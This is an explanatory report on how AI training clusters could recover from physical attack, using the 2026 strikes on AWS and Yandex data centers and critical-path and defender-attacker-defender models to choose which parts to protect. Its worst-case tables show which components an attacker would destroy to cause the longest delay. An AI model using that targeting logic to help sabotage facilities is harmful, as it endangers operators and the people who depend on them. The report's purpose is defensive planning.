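# Protecting Only the Critical Parts of an AI Cluster: Model Weights, Spare Chips, Transformers and Core Switches

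## What an AI cluster consists of and why someone might attack it

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips connected by a fast network so that they can work together on a single computation. These chips, called accelerators, do the repetitive arithmetic of AI models far faster than ordinary processors. They include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use clusters for training and inference. In training, the accelerators process an enormous amount of data and, over weeks or months, adjust the model's weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. In inference, accelerators use the finished weights to answer requests.

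The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. San Diego averages about 800 MW. Epoch AI counts the accelerators, the rest of each server and the switches between servers as IT power. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a fifth at a site like Amazon's, so the whole facility would need about 1,240 MW at peak. These figures are estimates. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The sites are still growing, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

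### From the grid to the racks

Electricity reaches a site of this size over a high-voltage line, commonly at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts. High voltage delivers the same power with less current, which saves energy because the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, but it is dangerous close to a building. According to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), large power transformers in a substation on the site step the grid voltage down, usually to between 11 and 33 kilovolts. The current then passes through switchgear (cabinets of breakers and meters) to much smaller distribution transformers beside the halls, which bring it down to 415 volts. Many developers also build gas-fired power plants for their data centers, often alongside a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

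Backup power covers short interruptions. Batteries typically carry the computing load for five to ten minutes, diesel generators start within about one minute, and the site commonly stores enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours. Longer outages are harder to cover because a gigawatt of diesel generation burns roughly six million litres a day. Generators on that scale could also reach the threshold for major permits under American air-pollution rules within a few hours of running. A government that feared for its AI programme might waive those rules, but the site would still need fuel deliveries.

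The electricity goes to the compute halls, the rooms or buildings that hold the racks of accelerators with their cooling and power distribution. One building that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues examined has a capacity of 48 MW in five halls. Each hall consists of four pods, each with its own generators, distribution transformers and batteries. Designers size the pods to match equipment that is already mass-produced. They do this to lower the price and speed up construction, but it also helps with repairs.

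Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Epoch AI describes how the water then carries the heat out of the building to equipment that releases it outdoors. This equipment has to stand in the open air, whatever is built around the hall. Cooling failures also tend to be more disruptive than electrical faults, though less common.

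Short links carry data between the accelerators in a rack, and layers of switches carry it between racks. The core network consists of the upper layers of switches and the fibre that connect racks and halls into one cluster. Training depends heavily on it because the accelerators exchange partial results at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest exchange. A site that lost its core network but kept its racks would be left with many small clusters, which could handle much inference but not the largest training runs. Inference depends less on the core network because each request uses few machines. Distant sites can also handle requests with little added delay, since a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

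Storage systems hold the training data and, more importantly for recovery, the checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state, from which the run can resume. It contains the weights, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the position in the data. Developers save checkpoints regularly because hardware fails often in a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one drive, so although the weights take a gigawatt site months to produce, they are the easiest part of the site to copy and lock away. A protected store for weights and checkpoints is called a weight vault.

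### Parts in the thousands and parts in handfuls

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a site a little below one gigawatt, with 824 MW of IT power, a capital cost of $31.2 billion, and computing capacity equal to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100s, an older accelerator used as a common unit. Each of the newer chips at Abilene is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the site would have about 400,000 accelerators, in about 5,600 racks if each holds 72.

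Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that a typical power transformer is rated at 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt, and a distribution transformer at 2.5 to 3 MVA. With a tenth of each rating held back as a margin, a facility that needs 1,240 MW would have roughly 14 to 28 power transformers and 460 to 550 distribution transformers, not counting spares. A campus that bought larger units or generated much of its own power would have fewer power transformers.

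| Part | Rough number at a site near one gigawatt | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 400,000 | Mass-produced, but costly and in heavy demand |
| Racks | 5,600 | Mass-produced |
| Distribution transformers | 460 to 550 | Standard sizes that many industries use |
| Diesel generators | Hundreds | Standard sizes |
| Core network switches | Hundreds or more, depending on the design | Commercial products that engineers must set up for the site |
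| Power transformers | 14 to 28 | Custom-made, with lead times above a year |
| Latest checkpoint | As many copies as the developer keeps | Only by repeating the training |

At a site with 14 power transformers, losing three would cut the power supply by about a fifth, while losing a hundred racks would cut computing capacity by less than two percent. Replacement transformers are slow to arrive because manufacturers build each one for a particular transmission line, and the core requires a special steel that few mills make. Even so, a spare transformer or two costs far less than a useful reserve of accelerators, because computing equipment accounts for most of the price of a site.

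### Why anyone would attack one

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, give the general military reasons for attacking data centers. Data centers are large, fixed and expensive, they depend on local power, water and data lines, and damage to one also hurts every organisation that relies on it. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) describes the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, adds attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine.

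A rival might attack a frontier training site to delay a project. Epoch AI judged in late 2025 that developers would probably keep training their largest models at single sites for about two years, since the sites were growing fast enough that developers would not need to spread the work. The rival would then have only one site to disable. According to the same analysis, such a site is hard to hide because its cooling equipment is large enough to identify in satellite images.

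One theory of why a state might attack an AI cluster is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published later that year. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. Capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival, and the threat would deter bids for dominance much as the prospect of mutual destruction deters nuclear war. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to, potentially, physical strikes on data centers. The proposal assumes that such sabotage is relatively easy, and a project that could quickly repair the damage would weaken that assumption.

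### Four classes of damage

A recovery plan can sort attacks by the damage they leave, because a burned data hall needs the same repairs whoever started the fire. Four classes of attack require noticeably different preparations.

1. Power equipment lost, halls intact. The accelerators still work and the checkpoints are safe, but the affected halls stay dark until replacement transformers or switchgear arrive and crews connect them.
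2. One hall burned or contaminated. Soot and water from firefighting can ruin electronics that the flames never reach, so the loss may extend to every rack in the room. The other halls can carry on, provided that their power and data do not run through the damaged one.
3. All halls destroyed. Buildings, cooling and accelerators go together. Recovery then means construction, unless the developer has spare accelerators and another building with enough power and cooling to run them.
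4. Repeated strikes. An attacker who comes back can destroy finished repairs and use up the spares. The size of the reserve and the safety of the repair crews may then count for more than the speed of any single repair.

This list excludes purely digital sabotage unless it causes physical damage, although a clean checkpoint kept in a vault also helps against tampering.

### Selective hardening, its rivals and the measure of success

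Selective hardening means physically protecting a few parts of a facility and leaving the rest exposed. In an AI cluster, the candidates are stored weights and checkpoints, spare accelerators, power transformers and core network switches. The owner accepts that an attack may wreck the data halls, and spends the money on protecting the parts whose loss would delay bringing the halls back into service.

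Hardening the halls would protect the accelerators where they work, but a hardened hall still needs a gigawatt of electricity and must shed nearly a gigawatt of heat. The Lowy Institute points to the exposed cooling units, generators and turbines on which data centers depend. Unless the owner protects those too, an attack on them could leave the hall intact but idle.

The other rival approach is dispersal, which spreads computing over several distant sites so that one attack cannot stop all of it. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to make it a priority. The American Security Project also considers duplicate systems, in the same region or hundreds of miles away, central to surviving the most extreme threats. Duplicates are hard to obtain while demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and links between distant sites add points of failure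 to a training run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts resilience measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next one. Hardened halls resist an attack, dispersed sites absorb it, and selective hardening mostly helps a cluster recover from it. Selective hardening therefore fails almost by definition if it is judged by whether the site survives the attack.

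Recovery time is a better measure than model survival, which is too coarse to separate good plans from bad ones. Recovery time is the time from an attack until a stated share of the lost computing capacity works again. The definition must include the share because the first tenth of a cluster may return in weeks and the last tenth in years. Suppose two developers lose all their halls, but both have their weights safe in vaults. If one resumes training at half its old capacity after three months and the other after two years, both models have survived, but only the first developer can still compete.

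The harm from a delay depends on how fast competitors are adding computing capacity. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At Abilene, builders needed about sixteen months from clearing the land to running the first 103 MW, and another thirteen to reach 824 MW. If a developer had to rebuild from bare ground at that pace, the largest site's capacity would double about four times during those 29 months if the trend held. Emergency construction might go faster, and a site that still had its substation and foundations would take less time to rebuild, but a delay of months would still matter more than it would for a warehouse.

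Recovery time also shows which protection is worth paying for. Because repairs can overlap, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Suppose new power transformers take twelve months to arrive, new accelerators take five and network repairs take one, all three jobs can proceed at once, and a month of testing follows. The site would recover in thirteen months. Spare accelerators would not shorten this, but spare transformers would cut it to six months if crews could install them during the five-month wait for accelerators.

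*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a similar constraint at the scale of whole countries, which can use only as many accelerators as their electricity and water supplies can support. Its model includes skilled workers, who are slow and expensive to train, among the inputs that a rival might try to degrade. Even a site with every spare part will have to wait if the few engineers who can bring a high-voltage substation into service are busy elsewhere.

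## What strikes on data centers in 2026 destroyed and how long repair took

Drones hit Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 and Yandex's in Russia that October. Cloud data centers contain much of the equipment that a training cluster needs, but usually far fewer accelerators. Both companies issued updates while they worked, so we can follow the repairs by date. Most of the figures come from the companies, which had reason to reassure their customers.

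"Recovery" can mean three things in these updates. Data have recovered when users can read their files again. A service has recovered when it works again, whichever machines it runs on. Hardware has recovered when the owner has as much working equipment as before the attack. A training cluster's recovery time depends on hardware, but the companies reported mostly on data and services.

### Amazon in the Gulf

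Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. Customers can keep their data in one zone, several zones or several regions, and they pay more for extra copies.

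- 3 March: AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near another, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure. It already expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).
- 30 April: Neither region could support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) gives the outlook at that point as several more months of disruption, or nearly half a year in all.
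- Some months after the first strikes: Another attack hit the Bahrain data center. Iranian state media claimed that it had destroyed the site, as Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* recounts.
- 15 September: AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones, or only in Bahrain. It was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, and it gave no date for the end of repairs.
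- 16 October: AWS had committed itself to replacing the damaged equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

AWS told customers that the March strikes had caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. According to internal reports cited by Tech Newsday, one site lost 14 racks of servers and others suffered some damage, while water flooded parts of the infrastructure and the cooling failed.

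Fourteen racks would be a quarter of one percent of the about 5,600 at a site near one gigawatt. An ordinary data center has fewer racks, but losing fourteen still seems too small a loss to explain an outage of more than six months. The water and the failures of power and cooling probably account for much of the delay, since a rack that survives a fire cannot run in a wet hall without cooling.

Water used to put out a fire can damage equipment the fire never reached. It runs across floors and down through cable openings, picking up dust and salts that make it conduct electricity. It can short-circuit running equipment at once, and equipment that is switched off may still corrode over the following days if nobody dries and cleans it. Some data centers use gas instead, but gas works only while the room can hold it, and an attack may open holes in the walls.

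The April estimate proved too optimistic. Half a year from the first strikes would have ended around the start of September, but in mid-September AWS had written off the data in one UAE zone and was still working on the other two. The later attack may explain the outcome in Bahrain, but not the delay in the UAE. AWS had two months to inspect the damage before it made the estimate, so recovery planners should expect even a fairly late estimate to slip.

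In Bahrain, customers who had spread their data across zones could still lose it. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two buildings at once, but an attacker can deliberately hit several buildings in the same region.

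Copies in other regions held up much better. Careem, a Dubai taxi and delivery app, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight. AWS reported in September that most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

AWS's September announcement was about "resources and data" that existed only in the affected zone, according to the notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS could write those off and go on repairing the site. Some headlines made the announcement sound more final than it was, such as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), which suggests that Amazon had given up on the buildings.

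### Yandex in Russia

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxi, payment, email and many other services. Its cloud business, Yandex Cloud, served about 64,000 customers by mid-2026. All of this depended on six major data centers.

Yandex held regular drills in which it shut down one data center and shifted its load to the other five, according to Meduza, which cites BBC News Russian. If six equal sites share a load evenly, losing one gives each of the others a fifth more work, and losing three doubles the work of each remaining site. Enough spare capacity for the drill could therefore be far too little for an attack on several sites.

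- 8 to 11 October: Drones hit data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Two shut down completely and the Kaluga site lost part of its capacity, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode.
- 12 October: Yandex Cloud could offer only part of its computing capacity and limited how much more each customer could take. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.
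- 14 October: Critical services were running at reserve sites while the damaged equipment was still out of action, according to Antipov (2026), in *Минцифры готовит резервный аэродром для серверов. Яндекс спасают всей отраслью*.
- 28 October: Users could reach 96% of the data on Yandex Disk, the company's file storage for the public. The figure comes from a Yandex statement in Moskva News Agency's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*.
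- 29 October: Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).
- 10 November: Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud and could not recover the remaining 2.84%, as Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports.
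- 19 November: Access to data on Yandex Disk had reached 99.55%, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026).
- 2 December: Yandex published its own account of the recovery, in which it put access to Disk files at 99.99%. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) covers it.

Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took the switch to emergency mode as a sign that Yandex had run out of spare capacity. The limits on new resources and the advice to use competitors fit that reading. After the second strike, Yandex had already agreed with three of those competitors to speed up the transfer of affected customers.

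The figures for Yandex Disk rose for five weeks because a file that users cannot open may still exist. Its drive may be intact in a building without power, or there may be a second copy that needs a server. On 28 October, users could not reach 4% of the data on Disk, but by December they could reach nearly all of that 4% again. A company that announced its losses in the first weeks could easily overstate them.

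Yandex attributed the permanent data losses in Yandex Cloud to critical equipment damage and the affected customers' lack of backups on the platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza estimates from the company's 2025 results that the missing data could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex Disk probably did better because Yandex decided how many copies of those files to keep, while cloud customers decided for themselves, and some chose to save money. Yandex has since turned on backups by default and is spreading its cloud computing over new, independent locations, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

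Much less information is available about the hardware. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, The Insider reports. Other market participants thought a large order would be nearly impossible to fill before the end of 2026. Yandex could not give a timeline for restoring its damaged infrastructure. Six months from the strikes is April 2027, so nobody can check the estimate yet. Crews would still have to install and test the equipment after it arrived.

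An earlier accident had exposed another weakness. One Yandex data center had two power lines, either of which could supply it alone, but both started at the same substation. An incident at that substation cut off both lines and took the data center down for the first time in its 15-year history, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*.

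### Soot and the three supercomputers

Many data centers save energy by cooling their racks with outdoor air, which fans draw in through filters and push past the servers. Puzyrevskiy's *Infrastructure updates* describes a Yandex data center that works this way in summer and winter. If something burns nearby, the same fans can pull smoke into the racks.

Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which first appeared on the Russian science site T-invariant, explains how soot damages circuit boards. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the metal tracks on a board lie very close together. Soot that settles between two tracks can connect them, which short-circuits the board and may burn it out. Other products of the fire corrode the tracks and connectors.

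A short circuit needs electricity, so a dirty board may survive if nobody switches it on before it is cleaned. Corrosion continues with the power off, and faster in damp air, so soot and firefighting water together are especially harmful. Crews therefore need to cut the power, dry the room and clean the boards quickly, even if the hall will have no electricity for months.

Yandex had three supercomputers at the damaged sites and used all three for AI. Four specialists told T-invariant they were convinced that the company's computing capacity was seriously damaged, mainly because of the outdoor-air cooling. According to T-invariant's 15 October article, cleaning could take months. Replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because Russia has trouble buying them.

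On 26 October, Yandex said that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers. It had moved them out and was setting them up at new computing sites, where they would continue to train language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

The specialists had inferred the damage from the design of the buildings, and they acknowledged that much depended on the condition of the filters. Yandex had seen the machines, but it also had a commercial interest in reporting good news. It moved all three within three weeks, which supports its account, since badly burned computers would hardly have been worth moving. Some soot may still have reached the boards without doing lasting harm. The most convincing evidence would be a return to full performance, but the machines were not yet back in service on 26 October.

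If Yandex's account is right, a data center can shut down completely while its most valuable computers survive. Moving them to another building may then be the quickest way to get them working again. Yandex could do this fairly easily because, according to a source cited by Forbes Russia, the three machines do not depend on one another, so it did not need one new site that could hold them all.

The three machines are also small by the standards of frontier AI. The Insider puts their combined capacity at 50.36 petaflops, or about 50,000 trillion calculations per second. They use Nvidia A100s, each of which can perform at most about 19.5 trillion calculations per second in the high-precision arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings. The machines therefore probably contain a few thousand accelerators in total, around one percent of the number at a site of about one gigawatt. A few thousand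 A100s and their servers need only a few megawatts, which many existing data centers could provide.

Moving a frontier cluster would be much harder. Each rack weighs more than a tonne, and crews would have to connect it to liquid cooling and to thousands of other racks. The main obstacle would be finding a building with hundreds of megawatts of spare power. A developer that saved a tenth of its racks might still find room for them, perhaps at several sites, and use them for inference or smaller training runs.

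The specialists thought liquid-cooled components would be better protected in a fire, although Yandex had only begun to introduce them in the summer of 2026. Liquid cooling should reduce the danger from soot because a hall of liquid-cooled racks does not need to draw large amounts of outdoor air past its accelerators. But soot can still get in through a broken wall or a ventilation duct, and many of these racks use fans to cool their smaller components.

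### Why services came back before hardware

| | Amazon, after the March strikes | Yandex, after the first strike on 8 October |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Overnight for one customer that moved to other regions | Key functions back after three weeks |
| Data | Permanent losses announced after six and a half months, with two zones unfinished | Permanent cloud losses announced after about five weeks |
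| Hardware | Replacement unfinished after more than seven months | Deliveries alone expected to take up to six months |

A service can return once its owner has working machines, a copy of the data and a network connection, all of which can be at other sites. Yandex used its remaining data centers and rented space from others, and Careem used servers that Amazon already had elsewhere, so neither company had to wait for replacement equipment to be manufactured.

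The chance of recovering data depends mostly on decisions made before the attack, especially whether the customer kept a backup, although engineers can salvage drives from a burned building. Restoring a surviving copy can still take weeks. According to Moskva News Agency, Yandex said in October that it was returning files to Disk gradually as it spread its capacity over independent sites owned by other companies. The hardware shortage was therefore slowing data recovery too.

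Hardware takes longest because someone has to manufacture, deliver and install it. It is also the part of the recovery with the least public information. Yandex published the share of files that users could open, to two decimal places, but as of 12 October it had not disclosed how much equipment it would need to replace. Without that number, outsiders can't work out when it had recovered half, or nine tenths, of its lost computing capacity. Readers who saw only the headlines about restored services might conclude that Yandex had recovered in three weeks.

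### What these cases can show about training clusters

The physical lessons apply best to AI clusters. Water and soot would spread through a hall of accelerators much as they do through a hall of ordinary servers, and the accelerators cost far more. A training site also depends on outside power and cooling at least as heavily as an ordinary data center does. The second attack in Bahrain shows that an owner may have to plan for repeated strikes during repairs.

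The quick return of services is a poor guide to how soon a large training run could resume. A cloud service can run on a modest number of servers in several places, and much inference could probably move the same way. A training run that filled a gigawatt site could not, because hardly any other site would be large enough, and those few would be busy. Even with every checkpoint saved, the developer could have nowhere to continue the run at full speed.

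The repair times are also hard to apply to a frontier developer, which would face different conditions from either company. Amazon could serve its Gulf customers from other regions, which made a quick repair less urgent. It also had reason to hesitate before installing new servers in the Gulf. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, and the UAE was reviewing its building plans. A developer that feared losing a race would probably accept more risk and pay more for speed.

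Repairing a frontier site could take more or less time than the six months estimated for Yandex. Yandex had plenty of reason to hurry but limited access to suppliers. It would have to buy through several channels, some of them abroad, and could not easily replace its American chips. An American developer could order directly from the manufacturer, but it might need hundreds of thousands of the newest accelerators when every competitor wanted them too.

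Protecting data is the one task that is clearly easier for an AI developer than it was for Yandex. The 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost would be enough to store 50,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights. A developer can also decide how to back up all its data, whereas Yandex had to rely on thousands of customers to decide for themselves. However, Yandex could lose 2.84% of its customers' data and keep operating, but a developer that lost a similarly small share would have to repeat weeks or months of training if that share included the only copy of its latest checkpoint.

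Neither case gives a repair time for a large power transformer or for the core network of a training cluster. AWS mentioned disrupted power, and Yandex lost whole sites, but their updates did not separate electrical repairs from other work. Estimates of those repair times have to come from manufacturers, electricity companies and the builders of large clusters.

Both companies also restored their services with machines, copies of data and staff from their surviving sites. Amazon had its other regions, and Yandex had three undamaged data centers out of six. A developer that trained its largest model at a single site might have only its vault, spare parts and whatever it could salvage from the halls.

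## How to estimate recovery time and choose what to protect

A developer can ask its suppliers how long each part of a destroyed cluster would take to replace, but it cannot simply add up the answers, because many repairs overlap. It can find the critical path the same way project managers do when scheduling a large construction job.

### Finding the critical path

The planner begins with one kind of damage, such as a burned hall or a lost substation, and lists every task between the attack and a working cluster. After a hall fire, the list might run from making the building safe to testing the new racks. For each task, the planner records how long it takes and which tasks must finish before it can start. Crews cannot install racks before the hall has a floor and a roof, but the manufacturer can build the racks in the meantime.

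The planner then works forward through the list. A task's earliest finishing time is its own duration plus the latest finishing time among the tasks it has to wait for. The earliest finishing time of the last task is the recovery time. The planner then works backward from the end to find each task's slack, which is how long it can be delayed without extending the recovery time. The tasks with no slack make up the critical path.

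Suppose builders need nine months for a hall, the manufacturer needs seven for the accelerators, and installation takes two months once both are ready. The site recovers after eleven months. Finishing the hall three months early would save only two months, because the accelerators would then arrive last.

Shortages of workers and money can also delay recovery. Two jobs that could physically overlap must be done one after the other if only one crew can do both. In *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) let the project manager spend a limited budget to speed up tasks, but each task has a minimum duration that no extra spending can reduce. Overtime pay may get a hall built sooner, but it does little to speed up delivery of a transformer if the factory is already working at full capacity. Money for faster repairs should go first to tasks on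 the critical path that extra spending can shorten.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real site. An attack destroys every part in the table.

| Part | Invented time to replace it |
|---|---|
| Power transformers | 24 months |
| Compute halls | 10 months |
| Accelerators | 8 months |
| Core switches | 5 months |
| Model weights | 6 months of retraining, once everything else works |

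The first four jobs start on the day of the attack and run in parallel. Retraining comes afterwards because it needs the finished cluster. The developer considers itself fully restored when the cluster is back at its old size and has its model again. This is a stricter standard than recovery time, which covers only computing capacity. The time to full restoration is the longest of the first four times, plus six months for retraining if the weights are gone.

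If the developer loses everything, recovery takes 24 + 6 = 30 months. A weight vault removes the need for retraining and cuts this to 24 months. If the developer protects the transformers but not the weights, the halls become the longest job and recovery takes 10 + 6 = 16 months. If it protects both, recovery takes 10 months.

Protecting the transformers saves 14 months rather than 24, because the developer still has to wait ten months for the halls. Protecting a part on the critical path can shorten recovery only to the length of the next-longest chain of tasks. The vault saves its full six months because no other repair overlaps with retraining.

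Once the transformers and weights are safe, protecting other components doesn't shorten recovery. Even with a full reserve of accelerators and switches, the developer would still wait ten months for halls to put them in. To recover sooner, it would have to build faster or find another building. If it could build the halls in six months, the eight-month wait for accelerators would become the longest delay, and only then would spare accelerators save time.

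The example assumes that a protected part is ready to use at once. A spare transformer in storage still needs to be transported, installed and tested, so the real reduction in recovery time would be somewhat smaller.

### Three ways to measure recovery

A single date hides how the capacity comes back. A planner can measure the time until the cluster resumes work at any scale, the time until it regains full capacity, or the total computing lost along the way. The total computing lost is the shortfall in capacity added up over the whole recovery:

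L = ∫₀ᵀ [C₀ − C(t)] dt

Here C₀ is the capacity before the attack, C(t) is the working capacity t months after it, and T is the month in which the site is fully restored. If C₀ equals 1, the result is in months of the full cluster's work. The three measures can favour different plans, as these invented cases show.

| Plan | How capacity returns | First computing | Full capacity | Computing lost |
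|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of it in month 12 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 cluster-months |
| B | Half in month 4, the rest in month 18 | 4 months | 18 months | 11 cluster-months |
| C | A tenth in month 1, the rest in month 16 | 1 month | 16 months | 14.5 cluster-months |

Plan C restores some computing first, plan A restores the whole cluster first, and plan B loses the least computing in total. A developer that mainly needs to keep answering customers' requests might choose C. One whose next training run needs the entire cluster would choose A. A developer with many smaller jobs can use whatever capacity is available, so it might choose B.

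The comparison should also allow for growth. If the site had been due to double in size after six months, a twelve-month outage would mean losing 18 cluster-months instead of 12, even if the site came back at the larger size.

These measures matter most when a developer can afford to protect only some of its transformers. A cluster's working capacity is limited by its scarcest essential part, so if there is power for only a quarter of the racks, only a quarter can run. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has its weights in a vault and protects a quarter of its transformers. A quarter of the cluster can then start in month 10, when the halls are ready, which cuts the computing lost from 24 cluster-months to 20.5. Full capacity still takes 24 months, so a planner who looked only at that date would miss this benefit.

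### When the attacker chooses after seeing the defences

So far the damage has been fixed in advance. A real attacker may see which parts the developer has protected and strike the others. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, set out a way to plan for this, called the defender-attacker-defender model. The defender chooses what to protect, the attacker then chooses what to destroy, and the defender does the best it can with what remains. In symbols, the defender solves:

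min over w [ max over x [ min over y T(w, x, y) ] ]

Here w is the set of protected parts, x is the set of attacked parts, y is the repair plan and T is the resulting delay. Brown and colleagues measured harm by the cost of running a damaged system, such as a power grid, including the cost of unmet demand. For an AI cluster, delay can replace cost as the measure of harm.

The planner first finds the fastest repair for each combination of protection and attack. For each choice of protection, the planner then identifies the attack that causes the longest delay, and finally chooses the protection for which that delay is shortest. In its simplest form, the model treats a protected part as indestructible and fixes the number of parts that the attacker can destroy. The model also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the site and its defences. Brown and colleagues defend this last assumption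 as prudent, because a less well-informed attacker could not do more harm.

In the invented example, the fastest repair is easy to find because the first four jobs all overlap. The table gives the worst delay an attacker can cause by destroying one of the five parts, or two, and includes protected halls for comparison.

| Protected parts | Worst delay, one part destroyed | Worst delay, two parts destroyed |
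|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months |
| Weights | 24 months | 24 months |
| Transformers | 10 months | 16 months |
| Transformers and weights | 10 months | 10 months |
| Transformers and halls | 8 months | 14 months |

Once the transformers are protected, adding the vault doesn't shorten the delay from an attacker who can destroy only one part, because the attacker will hit the halls, which take longer to rebuild than the model takes to retrain. If the attacker can destroy two parts, the vault cuts the delay from 16 months to 10. Destroying two well-chosen parts causes as much delay as destroying all five, because the total delay is the time for the slowest replacement plus the time to retrain the model.

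A developer rarely knows how many parts an attacker could destroy, so Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of attacks. If a developer protects its transformers and halls because it expects to lose one part, but then loses two, it will wait 14 months instead of 10. If it prepares for two losses and suffers one, it will wait 10 months instead of 8, a smaller mistake. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* likewise finds that a defender that plans for an attack on one target has higher expected losses when the attacker may strike several. Hardened halls would also cost far more than a vault, so protecting transformers and weights is the better choice in this example.

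Five parts give only 32 possible sets to protect, which a planner can check by hand or in a spreadsheet. The number of sets grows quickly with more parts. Church and Scaparra (2005), in *Protecting Critical Assets*, count over 55 million cases for a system of 20 sites when the owner protects seven and the attacker destroys four. Their mathematical program finds the best choice without checking every case. A planner can also keep the problem small by grouping identical parts.

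### Why ranking parts one at a time can mislead

Many organisations decide what to protect by ranking their assets. The US Army, for example, considers how essential and vulnerable an asset is, how hard it would be to restore and how likely an enemy is to attack it. A planner can then protect assets in order of rank until the money runs out.

Brown and colleagues consider such lists seriously flawed because the best pair of items to protect may not include the best single item. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would keep it in the centre, but a town with two might do better to station them in two other places. In the invented example, the weights rank fourth by the delay from losing each part alone, but they become the second priority if an attacker can destroy two parts. This is because retraining adds to any other delay, whereas rebuilding the halls and replacing the accelerators can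 happen at the same time.

Planners can misjudge backup equipment in another way. Suppose two power lines supply a site, and either can carry the full load. Losing one causes no delay, so both would rank last on the list, even though losing both would shut the site down. Protecting one line prevents a shutdown, and protecting the other as well adds nothing.

Brown and colleagues measured a similar effect in a standard test grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. If a cautious planner protected all four lines in that attack and chose the other four as well as possible, the worst remaining attack would cost about $538,000 an hour. The best plan protected only two of those four lines and reduced the worst cost to about $421,000 an hour, so the cautious plan's worst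 cost was almost 28% higher. The original attack did so much harm because the four losses compounded one another, and protecting two of the lines was enough to prevent that.

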